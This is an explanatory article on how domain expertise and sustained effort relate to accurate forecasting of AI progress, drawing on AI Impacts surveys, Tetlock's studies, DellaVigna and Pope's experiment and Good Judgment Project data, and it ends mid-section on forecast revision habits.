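# Domain expertise and sustained effort in forecasting AI progress

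## What do expertise, effort and accuracy mean in forecasting?

Forecasting AI progress means putting dates or probabilities on what AI systems will be able to do. AI researchers are an obvious group to ask because they know the technology. Psychologists who run forecasting tournaments have found that prediction is also partly a separate skill, which people can improve with training and practice, and that some people become good at it without specialist knowledge. These findings don't settle how much of a forecast's accuracy comes from knowing the field and how much from the effort put into the forecast.

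It is not obvious whether an expert's quick forecast deserves more trust than a non-expert's careful one. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked machine-learning researchers for their "current best guesses". It defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked how many years it would be until respondents expected a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI existing. AI Impacts told respondents that the whole questionnaire would take about 15 minutes, so a researcher is unlikely to have spent much more than a minute on these three numbers. Someone with no background in machine learning might instead spend several days on them, looking up how earlier predictions turned out, working out how fast AI systems have improved, and arguing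 about the answers with friends.

Two forecasts labelled "expert" can rest on very different amounts of work. When AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, the median time spent was 16 minutes, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Only 7.6% of those asked said they had earlier given "a great deal" of thought to when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. On a companion question about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 10.3% chose the top answer, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) describes as "This has been a particular interest of mine". Grace and colleagues take these low figures as a reassuring sign that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that its experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each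 survey and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their forecasts across the first three surveys.

### Sufficient, necessary or merely useful

Arguments about experts and forecasting often conflate three claims. The first is that expertise is sufficient, so anyone who knows machine learning well will forecast it well. The second is that expertise is necessary, so nobody without it can forecast AI well. The third and most modest is that expertise helps, so if two people have the same practice and put in the same effort, the one who knows the field will tend to be more accurate.

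Poor scores from a large group of experts would refute the claim that expertise is sufficient for accurate forecasting, and consistently good scores from non-specialists would refute the claim that it is necessary. Neither result would show whether expertise helps. Testing that would take a much harder study, one that compares experts and non-experts who had the same time, training and questions.

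Grace and colleagues treat expertise in AI research as helpful for forecasting AI progress, but not sufficient. They describe their respondents as experts in AI research, "not AI forecasting", who may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI progress. They still think that familiarity with the technology puts researchers in a good position to make educated guesses.

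In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 people who forecast world events in a two-year tournament. One question where domain knowledge could help was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. A newspaper reader might see that a majority of the Assembly favoured recognition and conclude that it was imminent. Someone who knew the institution would also know that permanent members of the Security Council have many ways to delay a vote. This knowledge is an advantage, but a diligent outsider could probably have acquired it in an afternoon's reading. Non-specialists can look up some of what experts remember, which is one reason it is so hard to separate expertise from effort.

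Contests between groups do not separate expertise from effort either. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) is a review that found surprisingly few studies comparing forecasters with experts. It also points out that habitual forecasters should beat the general public "simply through increased effort", even if their practice and training did nothing. Effort could also explain any win over experts who were busy with their day jobs. For machine learning in particular, the review suggests there could be significant returns to expertise, but gives that only a 40% probability.

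### Who is an expert, and who is a forecaster

A domain expert is a person with professional or academic knowledge of the field, whatever their record as a forecaster. For their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues defined experts as people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. A generalist forecaster regularly makes scored predictions on many subjects without being a specialist in them. A generalist may still be well educated. Mellers and colleagues required participants to have at least a bachelor's degree, and 64% had some postgraduate training.

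A superforecaster is a generalist forecaster who ranked among the most accurate in earlier tournaments. The word comes from the Good Judgment Project, which selected the top 2% of its forecasters each year. Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, has since added top performers from its public forecasting site.

The same person can be a domain expert, a generalist and a superforecaster. A machine-learning researcher who also forecasts elections and oil prices is a domain expert on AI questions and a generalist on the rest, and if her scores put her in the top 2%, she is a superforecaster too. Domain expertise is specific to a subject, whereas the superforecaster title is based on a past record, mostly in geopolitics. Only scores on AI questions can show whether a record in geopolitics carries over to AI.

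### What counts as effort

"Effort" is as loose a word as "expertise", and it covers four kinds of work.

- Homework is the research a forecaster does on a particular question before answering it. Mellers and colleagues give the case of whether the price of Brent crude oil would exceed $115 a barrel by a given date. The useful facts are how far the current price is from $115 and how often the price has moved that far in the time available.
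- Deliberation is the time spent weighing what the homework turned up, alone or in argument with others.
- Belief updating means going back to a forecast and revising it while the question is still open.
- Practice with feedback means making many forecasts, seeing how they scored, and adjusting.

Sustained effort is work of these kinds kept up over months or years.

Some kinds of effort are easier to measure than others. Mellers and colleagues timed how long people viewed a question before forecasting and counted how many forecasts they made on each. Viewing time doesn't separate reading from thinking, and it misses any reading people did beforehand. Updating is easier to measure. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and participants made an average of 1.58 forecasts per question, or a little more than one revision for every two questions. The researchers provided feedback by recalculating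 everyone's score whenever a question closed and posting leaderboards.

A one-off survey involves almost no sustained effort. The respondent answers once, has no chance to revise her forecast, and cannot learn her score on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) until the question resolves. Even a very conscientious respondent can only research the question and think it over before answering.

### How to score a forecast

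Forecasters must determine what happened before they can score a forecast, a step they call resolution. A good question names the source or rule for resolving it in advance. One question in the tournament asked about a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China in 2012. The organisers defined "significant" as at least 20 infected people and five casualties to prevent later disputes about the word.

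The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened:

B = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to outcome i, and oᵢ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 75% to "yes", and so 25% to "no", and the answer turns out to be yes. Her score is

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125.

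Had the answer been no, the same forecast would have scored (0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125, nine times worse. Saying 50% on a yes-or-no question gives 0.5 whatever happens. Certainty gives 0 when right and 2 when wrong. (Some publications count only the "yes" term, which halves every number, so it pays to check the scale before comparing scores from different studies.)

The squares are there for a reason. Suppose the forecaster privately believes that the event has probability q, and reports p. The score she should expect is

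2q(1 − p)² + 2(1 − q)p².

The slope of this expression with respect to p is 4(p − q), which is zero only when p = q, so she does best by reporting what she believes. If she believes 75% and reports it, she expects a score of 0.375. If she rounds up to 100% to sound decisive, she expects 0.5. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 75% chance will still get the bad score of 1.125 one time in four, so judging people's accuracy requires averaging their scores over many questions. In the tournament, a forecaster who spread probability evenly over the possible answers to every question would have scored 0.53, and the average participant scored 0.30. Participants chose which questions to answer and could improve their averages by choosing easy ones, so Mellers and colleagues compared each score with other people's scores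 on the same question.

### Some working vocabulary

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 75% chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy-five of them should happen. Good calibration is desirable, but it isn't enough to make forecasts useful. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning may be well calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

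That yearly average is a base rate, which is how often the same kind of event has happened in the past. Trend extrapolation means predicting a quantity by continuing its past rate of change. Mellers and colleagues taught both methods to the participants they trained, telling them to look for comparable cases and project persistent trends forward. Neither method requires deep knowledge of a subject, although choosing the right comparison or noticing that a trend is about to end may require some.

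An aggregate forecast combines many people's forecasts into one, for instance by taking the median. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each respondent's three answers and averaged the curves. Averaging helps when some forecasts are too high and others too low, because the errors cancel out, but it doesn't correct an error that everyone shares.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems are scored. Benchmarks appeal to forecasters because they produce a number, so a question such as whether any system will pass 80% on a given benchmark by December has a clear resolution and often a past trend to extrapolate. However, a high score may not mean equal ability at the work the tasks represent.

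An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, such as HLMI. In the 2023 survey, the aggregate forecast was a 10% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

### Near questions and far ones

Questions that resolve within a year or two can test forecasters because many answers arrive soon enough to score them. After only 25 of the tournament's 199 questions had closed, Mellers and colleagues could identify 100 strong forecasters and 100 weak ones, and the gap between the groups lasted for the rest of the two years. Some questions about AI progress also resolve quickly. Grace and colleagues note that an April 2024 report described AI as trailing humans in competition-level mathematics, and that three months later Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A forecast of that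 result made in April could have been scored within months.

A forecast for 2050 can't be scored yet, because the outcome, o in the formula, is still unknown. A question about "HLMI by 2050" can resolve "yes" as soon as HLMI arrives, but it can't resolve "no" until 2050. Even then, people could argue for years over the answer, because AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". They would have to judge whether machines could do a task better and more cheaply than a person, even if nobody had used machines for that task.

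Early dates on the same curve don't help much either. If 2027 ended without HLMI, the aggregate forecast of 10% would score 0.02 and a sceptic's forecast of 1% would score 0.0002. Both scores are excellent, the difference is tiny, and neither is much evidence about who is right about 2047. Changes in forecasts are no easier to grade. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. That may have been a sensible response to an eventful year or an overreaction, and there is no outcome yet to judge it by.

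The remaining evidence is indirect. Researchers can measure who does well on questions that resolve soon and assume that some of the skill carries over to distant ones. This assumption is reasonable but mostly untested. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) warn in *Forecasting AI Progress* that forecasting AI is extremely difficult, especially over longer periods. AI Impacts tells readers to treat its respondents' forecasts as "rough estimates".

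## Does knowing a field make someone good at predicting it?

The best-known test of expert forecasting took about twenty years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people who worked on politics and economics to predict events, waited to see what happened, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he collected more than 82,000 predictions from 284 experts. Collins writes in a review of the book, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, that the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field.

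Each question had three possible answers. Participants rated how likely each one was from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. A question might ask whether a government would lose ground, hold steady or gain at the next election, or whether GDP growth would come in below 1.75%, above 3.25% or somewhere between. (If the total of 82,000 counts every rating separately, the experts gave about 27,000 full answers.)

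Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and discrimination. Discrimination measures how well a forecaster gives high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning scores badly on discrimination.

The experts barely beat giving every answer a one-in-three chance, a strategy Tetlock called the "chimp". They lost to simple rules that predicted the recent past would continue. They lost by a wide margin to statistical models that use past data to estimate how a quantity depends on its own earlier values and on other variables. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* notes that these models beat every group of humans in the study.

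Knowledge did help, because the experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts Collins calls "truly woeful". The undergraduates presumably also differed from the experts in age and interest, so knowledge may not explain the whole gap. But experts did no better overall inside their own speciality than outside it. Tetlock called those forecasting outside their speciality "dilettantes", but technicalities and colleagues checked the book and found that these people also had PhD-level expertise, in a neighbouring area. The word has misled many readers into thinking that amateurs matched the experts. Tetlock's data therefore suggest that a broad education in politics and economics helps, and that specialising further adds little. The study included no practised generalist forecasters, so it can't show how experts compare with them.

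The economist Bryan Caplan has objected that Tetlock made random guessing look too good. The questions were hard and offered only plausible answers, so experts got no credit for ruling out absurd ones, such as GDP growing by a million per cent. This is a fair objection to the comparison with random guessing, but the extrapolation rules were tested on the same questions and still beat the experts.

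Collins offers the experts another partial excuse, that they had little at stake in Tetlock's survey and probably answered many questions off the top of their heads. If so, they might have done better with a week to work on each question. But Collins points out that this doesn't explain why specialists did no better in their own fields, where they should have had ready-made answers.

### What separated the better experts from the worse

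Style of thinking separated good forecasters from bad ones, but years of experience did not. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things, distrust grand theories and tolerate conflicting evidence. Foxes beat hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination but were still not very good at forecasting. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, against less than 7% for the worst hedgehogs.

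Foxes learned more than hedgehogs from unexpected results. Tetlock calculated how much each expert should have changed their beliefs, given the odds they had stated beforehand. Foxes made about 59% of the required change and hedgehogs about 19%. If experts should have lowered their confidence from 80% to 40%, a typical fox would have gone down to about 56% and a typical hedgehog to about 72%.

Both kinds of expert tended to forget that their whole view of the world might be wrong. Suppose an economist thinks a currency has a 90% chance of collapsing if her theory is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong, and she is 70% confident in the theory. Her forecast should be

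0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

Most of Tetlock's experts in effect reported the 90%. Specialist knowledge can make this mistake worse, because it gives experts more reasons to believe the theory. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock names overconfidence as the book's major finding.

Thinking style may also explain why specialising seemed not to matter. According to Overcoming Bias, foxes who were experts in a field predicted it better than foxes who were dilettantes. If specialists as a whole had no advantage, hedgehogs must have done worse in their own fields than outside them. The average could then show no effect even though knowledge helped some people and hurt others.

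The foxes had a weakness too. Tetlock asked some experts how likely Canada was to break up, then asked again with the same outcomes split into detailed scenarios with different election results, referendums and economic conditions. The probabilities should have added up to 1 both times, but in the detailed version their sum averaged 1.58 across all the experts and 2.09 among the foxes, who could imagine a plausible path to almost anything. When the experts scaled their numbers back to add up to 1, the foxes' forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. More deliberation doesn't always improve forecasts, at least when it consists of inventing scenarios.

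Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they really had, which makes it hard to learn from mistakes. Others said that they had been nearly right, though almost nobody said the same of their rivals.

### Why knowledge may not turn into skill

Psychologists have found real expertise in some professions and very little in others. In a 1992 paper, *Competence in Experts*, James Shanteau sorted professions by how well their members performed in studies of judgement. Weather forecasters, chess masters, astronomers and livestock judges did well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts did badly. Shanteau argued that this was largely because their tasks differed. Experts tend to do well when they face similar problems repeatedly, find out how they did, and judge physical things rather than human behaviour.

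In a 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that people can acquire skilled intuition only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues have a stable connection with what happens next, and people must have the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt and clear feedback. They agreed on this even though Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement and Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuitions he admired.

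Weather forecasting meets both conditions. The physics of the atmosphere doesn't change from one year to the next, and a forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day gets 365 results a year. In chess the rules are fixed, the whole position is visible, and a bad move often gets punished within minutes. (Chess masters are mostly choosing moves, not stating probabilities, so they are an example of expertise in general more than of forecasting.)

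An expert on the politics of one country is much worse off. If the country votes every four years, she will see ten general elections in a forty-year career. The parties, voters and electoral rules will change over that time, so the tenth election may not resemble the first. She can learn a great deal about the country and still get almost no practice at predicting its politics.

People can learn to predict a regular environment even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Poker players never know the next card, but they can become very skilled because the odds are stable and the hands come quickly. Prompt feedback is not enough if it is misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician who seemed unusually good at predicting which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he examined the patients' tongues with unwashed hands and infected them.

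The same account helps explain why statistical rules did so well in Tetlock's study. Politics and economics have some weak regularities, such as the tendency of growth rates and governments to persist. A formula applies such a pattern every time, while a person may miss it, or notice it but ignore it because the current case seems special.

Experience outside the laboratory loosely fits this pattern. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) cite evidence that taxi drivers make better decisions over time and that schoolteachers improve steadily in their first few years. Both jobs involve daily repetition and some feedback. The paper also cites studies in which experts were no more accurate than novices, even in medical judgements.

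### Predicting how hard people will work

DellaVigna and Pope, both economists, ran their own test of whether knowledge helps, on a subject where academics often give advice. They paid nearly 10,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small jobs, to alternate between pressing the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, with a point for each pair of presses. The economists split the workers among 18 treatments, which differed in one paragraph of the instructions. They offered some groups a bonus for every 100 points and others a donation to the Red Cross. They only asked the other groups to try hard or promised to show them how they ranked.

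DellaVigna and Pope then asked 314 behavioural economists, other economists and psychologists to predict the average score in 15 of the treatments, and 208 gave complete answers. The survey showed them the average scores in the other three, which were 1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with a bonus of 1 cent per 100 points, and 2,175 with a bonus of 10 cents per 100 points. The same survey went to 147 PhD students in economics, 158 undergraduates, 160 MBA students and 762 MTurk workers. People in every group had a chance of winning a cash prize, which was smaller the larger their errors were. DellaVigna and Pope did not look at the full results until the academics had answered.

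The academics did well as a group. Their average forecast missed by 94 points per treatment, about 5% of the typical score. Their largest error was for a bonus of 1 cent per 1,000 points. They expected such a small payment to have little effect and predicted 1,657 points, but the workers scored 1,883.

Individual academics were much less accurate, missing by 169 points on average, and the average forecast beat 96% of them. In any one treatment, about 37% of the academics beat the average, but they were different people each time. Averaging the forecasts of five academics cut the error to 114 points, and averaging twenty cut it to 99. An adviser who can reach five experts should therefore ask all five rather than spend much time working out which is best.

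DellaVigna and Pope measured accuracy mainly by the size of the error in points and by rank-order correlation, which is 1 if a forecaster puts all the treatments in the right order and about 0 if her order is no better than random. The results on expertise differed between the two measures.

| Group | Error of a typical individual (points) | Error of the group's average forecast (points) | Rank correlation, typical individual | Rank correlation, average forecast |
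|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic experts | 169 | 93 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| PhD students | 168 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Undergraduates | 188 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| MBA students | 198 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| MTurk workers | 272 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

Individual academics made smaller errors than individuals in every other group except the PhD students, who matched them. They were not reliably better than individuals in any other group at ranking the treatments, and their average forecast ranked them better than only the MBA students' average did. The MTurk workers' average forecast ranked the treatments almost perfectly, even though most of these workers had no training in economics. Averaging also removed the academics' advantage in error over the undergraduates, whose average forecast was slightly more accurate.

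A simple model makes sense of this. DellaVigna and Pope treat a forecast as the truth plus three kinds of error:

forecast = truth + shared error + personal bias + noise.

The shared error is the mistake everyone makes about a particular treatment, as with the tiny bonus. The personal bias is a tendency to guess too high or too low on every treatment, and the noise is whatever remains. Someone who guesses 200 points too low every time has an error of 200 points but a perfect rank correlation. The MTurk workers showed a milder form of this pattern. A quarter of them guessed at least 200 points too low on average, perhaps because the sliders on the survey page started too far to the left. Averaging cancels most of the noise, so each group's average forecast was much more accurate than its typical member's.

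A policymaker who wants to know which of several letters will work best may need only the ranking, and an online crowd can predict that well enough. Academics are more useful for deciding whether the effect justifies the cost, because they estimate its size better.

### Which experts were best, and whether they tried harder

Among the academics, no measure of expertise was associated with greater accuracy. Full and associate professors had somewhat larger errors than assistant professors, though the difference became unreliable once DellaVigna and Pope accounted for citations and field. Academics with more citations did no better, and behavioural economists did no better than people from other fields. Academics who had written a paper on a treatment's topic were no better at predicting that treatment, and the data rule out an improvement of more than about 5% of the typical error. About half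 of the academics had used MTurk in their own research, and they were no more accurate than the rest.

DellaVigna and Pope also tested whether familiarity with the task helps. They randomly assigned some MTurk workers to do the ten-minute key-pressing job before forecasting and others to spend the time listing economics blogs. The workers who had pressed the keys had errors 24 points larger, though the academics had expected the experience to help noticeably.

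These results are strong evidence against picking a forecaster by reputation, but weaker evidence against expertise itself. Everyone in the academic group already knew a lot about incentives, and they all learned from the survey how workers had responded to three levels of pay. The additional knowledge that a famous professor has over a junior one may not have helped with the remaining questions.

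DellaVigna and Pope checked whether the prominent academics had put in less effort. They recorded how long people took over the survey and whether they clicked on links to try the task or read its full instructions, and found no sign that the prominent academics had rushed. Effort varied more between groups. Academics, PhD students and MBA students spent 21 or 22 minutes on average, undergraduates 16 and MTurk workers 10. About 44% of academics tried the task, compared with 11% of undergraduates and none of the MTurk forecasters.

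Time made a difference mainly at the bottom. Students and MTurk workers who finished in under five minutes did clearly worse, and no academic was that quick. Above five minutes the pattern depended on the group:

- Among academics, more time brought no gain. Those who took 25 minutes or longer had errors about 30 points larger than those who took five to nine, possibly because they were doing something else at the same time.
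- Among students, accuracy was about the same whether they took five minutes or twenty-five.
- Among MTurk workers, those who took 10 to 14 minutes had errors about 19 points smaller than those who took five to nine.

Trying the task or reading the instructions made no visible difference in any group that did so. Answering the invitation promptly, a possible sign of enthusiasm, made no visible difference either. An earlier draft, DellaVigna and Pope's *Predicting Experimental Results* (2016), also reports that academics who took longer were significantly worse at ranking the treatments.

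DellaVigna and Pope also tried to increase forecasters' effort by paying more for accuracy. They offered about 250 additional MTurk workers up to $5 each, instead of a small chance of winning up to $100, and urged them to think hard. A worker who missed by 100 points per treatment would get $4.50, and one who missed by 300 would get 50 cents. The larger and more certain reward had no effect on accuracy.

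The forecasters in this experiment worked for only minutes. None of them spent a day reading about incentives, revised a forecast or practised with feedback, so the results provide little evidence about sustained effort. DellaVigna and Pope accept that experts might be more valuable where they have time to deliberate or run a pilot study, or where the subject has more economic and institutional detail than a key-pressing game.

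One short test identified accurate forecasters better than reputation or time spent did. The 15 treatments included a bonus of 4 cents per 100 points, whose effect a careful person could estimate from the results given for 1 cent and 10 cents. People who got this one right tended to do better on the others, especially outside the academic group. DellaVigna and Pope used this forecast, confidence and time taken to pick out the most promising fifth of the students. These students missed by 148 points on the remaining treatments, compared with 175 for the academics. With the same method, they found MTurk workers who were nearly as accurate individually as the academics and more accurate in groups of twenty, but they found no better-than-average group among the academics. Accuracy on the 4-cent question probably reflects care as well as ability, so it doesn't separate talent from effort.

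### Do practised forecasters beat experts?

The Good Judgment Project, which found the first superforecasters, also selected people on their record, and its success led to the popular claim that good generalists beat experts. When technicalities and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2022, they were 99% confident that forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple models. They could not be as confident that forecasters beat experts. Few studies had made that comparison, and in some of them the experts had aims other than accuracy, while others had too few experts to make a good aggregate forecast.

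In the best study the reviewers found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters won by a small margin, about 3%. The reviewers spent about two working weeks on the project and called most of their conclusions uncertain.

The most quoted claim in this debate is that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. The columnist David Ignatius reported a version of it in the *Washington Post* in November 2013, apparently from a leak. Good Judgment Inc. and others later cited an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues as support, and the paper does report a gap of about that size. On a variant of the Brier score, where lower is more accurate, the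 intelligence community scored 0.23 and the Good Judgment Project's best method scored 0.15, which is about 35% lower.

However, the 0.15 came from an algorithm that combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary participants and a few dozen superforecasters, rather than from superforecasters alone. The algorithm took their latest forecasts, gave more weight to people with better records and relevant expertise, and pushed the combined probability towards 0% or 100%. This last step can help when people know different things. If ten people each say 70% for ten separate reasons, the reasons together may justify 90%. A representative of Good Judgment Inc. confirmed to the reviewers that Goldstein and colleagues had not tested a group of only superforecasters.

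The two sides also combined their forecasts in different ways. The analysts used a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the probability. Markets with few traders tend to do worse than a well-designed algorithm. The Good Judgment Project's own market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. Much of the 30% gap may therefore be due to the project's algorithm, and nobody knows how the analysts would have scored if it had combined their forecasts. Goldstein and colleagues also picked the best method after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it.

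The analysts may not have been acting as experts. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, pointed out in reply to technicalities and colleagues that participants chose their own questions. A specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. The comparison may therefore have been between two groups of generalists, one of which had security clearance.

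None of this shows that experts are better, either. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment Inc. complained that most of the studies in the review didn't include superforecasters, so they are weak evidence against them. He would rather combine forecasters with experts than set them against each other. In a tournament on existential risk later in 2022, superforecasters and domain experts answered the same questions, including some about AI.

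Ruhl sees forecasting platforms more as a way to find good experts than as a way to beat experts, and considers them more reliable for this than looking for a PhD. The reviewers suggest, with a probability of only 33%, that becoming a top forecaster may not be very hard at present, and that expertise, some basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly may be enough to match the best.

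## Which kinds of effort go with accurate forecasts?

Most of what psychologists know about effort in forecasting comes from the tournament that produced the first superforecasters. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the tournament from 2011 to 2015, with five research teams competing to forecast world events. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, reports that each team recruited its own volunteers, who answered about 100 questions a year. Every day the teams sent their combined forecasts to an independent evaluator, who scored them once the outcomes were known.

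The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and his fellow psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best methods were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts and beat the plain average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60%. The largest part of this advantage, about 35%, came from the algorithm that combined the forecasts. Recruiting better forecasters, training them, and having them work in teams or prediction markets added roughly 10% each.

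The victory is therefore weak evidence about individual effort, and comparing the volunteers with one another is more informative. The government case study gives the normal workload as about an hour a week, but many volunteers spent dozens of hours a week. They received gift cards worth a couple of hundred dollars a year, regardless of their accuracy.

### What the accurate forecasters did

Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts from the first two years, made by 743 people on 199 questions. The first year began with 1,593 people making forecasts of this kind, but the analysis covers only those who took part in both years and made at least 30 forecasts, so everyone in the sample had already shown some persistence. It also leaves out the first year's superforecasters, who had moved into elite teams, though including them didn't change the results.

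The volunteers first took about two hours of tests covering intelligence, open-mindedness and knowledge of current affairs. The project then randomly assigned them to receive probability training or no training, and to work alone or in a team. Once the questions opened, the researchers tracked forecast updates, how many questions each person attempted and, in the second year, viewing time as a measure of deliberation.

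The table shows the correlation between each of these and the standardised Brier score, which adjusts for the difficulty of the questions a person chose. Lower scores are better, so a negative correlation means that people with more of the quality tended to be more accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with standardised Brier score |
|---|---|
| Belief updating (forecasts per question) | −0.49 |
| Deliberation time | −0.30 |
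| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Intelligence (tests combined) | −0.22 |
| Political knowledge (tests combined) | −0.22 |
| Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 |
| Number of questions attempted | 0.07 (not significant) |

Squaring each measure's correlation with accuracy gives the share of the variation in accuracy associated with that measure. This share is 24% for belief updating, 9% for deliberation and 5% for political knowledge.

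Updating a forecast as the deadline nears can improve a forecaster's scores. One question, released on 8 November 2011, asked whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through 31 January 2012, and he did. Suppose one forecaster says 85% and never updates. Her forecast scores 0.045. A second forecaster also starts at 85% but raises it to 95% at New Year and 99% in the last week. Those later forecasts score 0.005 and 0.0002. The second forecaster may know no more about Syria than the first, and part of her advantage is that she forecast again when Assad had less time left to lose power.

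Mellers and colleagues give the average deliberation time as 3.60 minutes in their text, but their table of averages labels the same number as seconds. They took logarithms of the times before averaging, so 3.6 may be in neither unit. If it is the natural logarithm of a time in seconds, a typical viewing lasted about 37 seconds. The correlation of −0.30 is unaffected, because switching between minutes and seconds shifts every logarithm by the same amount. But the paper doesn't support the claim that four minutes' thought is enough. DellaVigna and Pope found no gain from extra time among their academics, so the value of deliberation probably depends on the task.

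Attempting more questions, one rough measure of practice, did not go with greater accuracy. People who attempted more questions also tended to spend less time on each, which may have cancelled any benefit. A better hint that practice matters is that scores on a test of spatial pattern puzzles had a correlation of −0.22 with performance on the first 50 questions and only −0.10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues had suggested beforehand that such a decline would point to practice helping less gifted people catch up.

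Discussion also seems to be a useful kind of effort. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) found that team members who wrote more comments to each other were more accurate. The number of comments correlated with forecasting error at −0.19 in the first year and −0.22 in the second.

Thinking style mattered less than Tetlock's earlier study of experts would suggest. When the project asked volunteers whether they were more like foxes or hedgehogs, their answers had almost no relation to accuracy. Self-described hedgehogs did slightly worse, with a correlation of 0.09. This is a weak test, though, because it relies on how people see themselves.

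### Knowledge still counted

A multiple correlation measures how well several variables together predict accuracy when each has its best weight, and its square is the share of the variation in accuracy they account for. Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness reached 0.31 (10% of the variation), and training and teamwork reached 0.34 (12%). The two measures of effort, updating and deliberation, reached 0.54 (29%). All seven variables together reached 0.64 (41%), and the percentages for the three groups add up to more than 41% because the groups overlap. A manager choosing forecasters would therefore learn more from watching them work for a while than from giving them tests. Mellers and colleagues caution that they fitted these correlations directly to the data, and that all of them would be smaller for new forecasters or questions.

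Knowledge was associated with accuracy even after accounting for effort. Adding the three tested traits to the two effort measures raised the multiple correlation from 0.54 to 0.58. People with more political knowledge were also more accurate in a model that controlled for updating, deliberation, intelligence, open-mindedness, training and teamwork. The coefficient for knowledge was −0.16 (95% interval −0.28 to −0.05), with negative values indicating greater accuracy.

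People who did well on the tests of political knowledge also updated their forecasts more often. In a separate analysis, updating accounted for a little under half of the link between knowledge and accuracy. Mellers and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people may enjoy the task more and so work harder at it, or that people may become knowledgeable by working hard at it.

### How accurate forecasters revise

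A forecaster who returns to a question every week might move her estimate by two points each time or swing between 20% and 80%, and a count of her forecasts doesn't distinguish the two. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied which kinds of revision go with accuracy, using data from all four years of the tournament. Its main sample was 515 people who worked alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The data covered 481 questions, and the average person attempted 113.

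They measured three habits and illustrated them with a forecaster who gives Assad a 25% chance of losing power by a certain date. She later enters 25% again, then moves to 45%, then drops to 9%.

- Her frequency is 3, the number of forecasts on the question without the repeated one.
- Her magnitude is 28 percentage points, the average of a 20-point rise and a 36-point fall.
- Her confirmation rate is 25%, because one of her four entries repeated the previous number.

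A forecaster who happens to start close to the answer on a few questions will score well on them and need only small revisions. To keep such luck from creating a false link between small revisions and accuracy, Atanasov and colleagues randomly split each person's questions in half. They measured habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this with 50 different splits.

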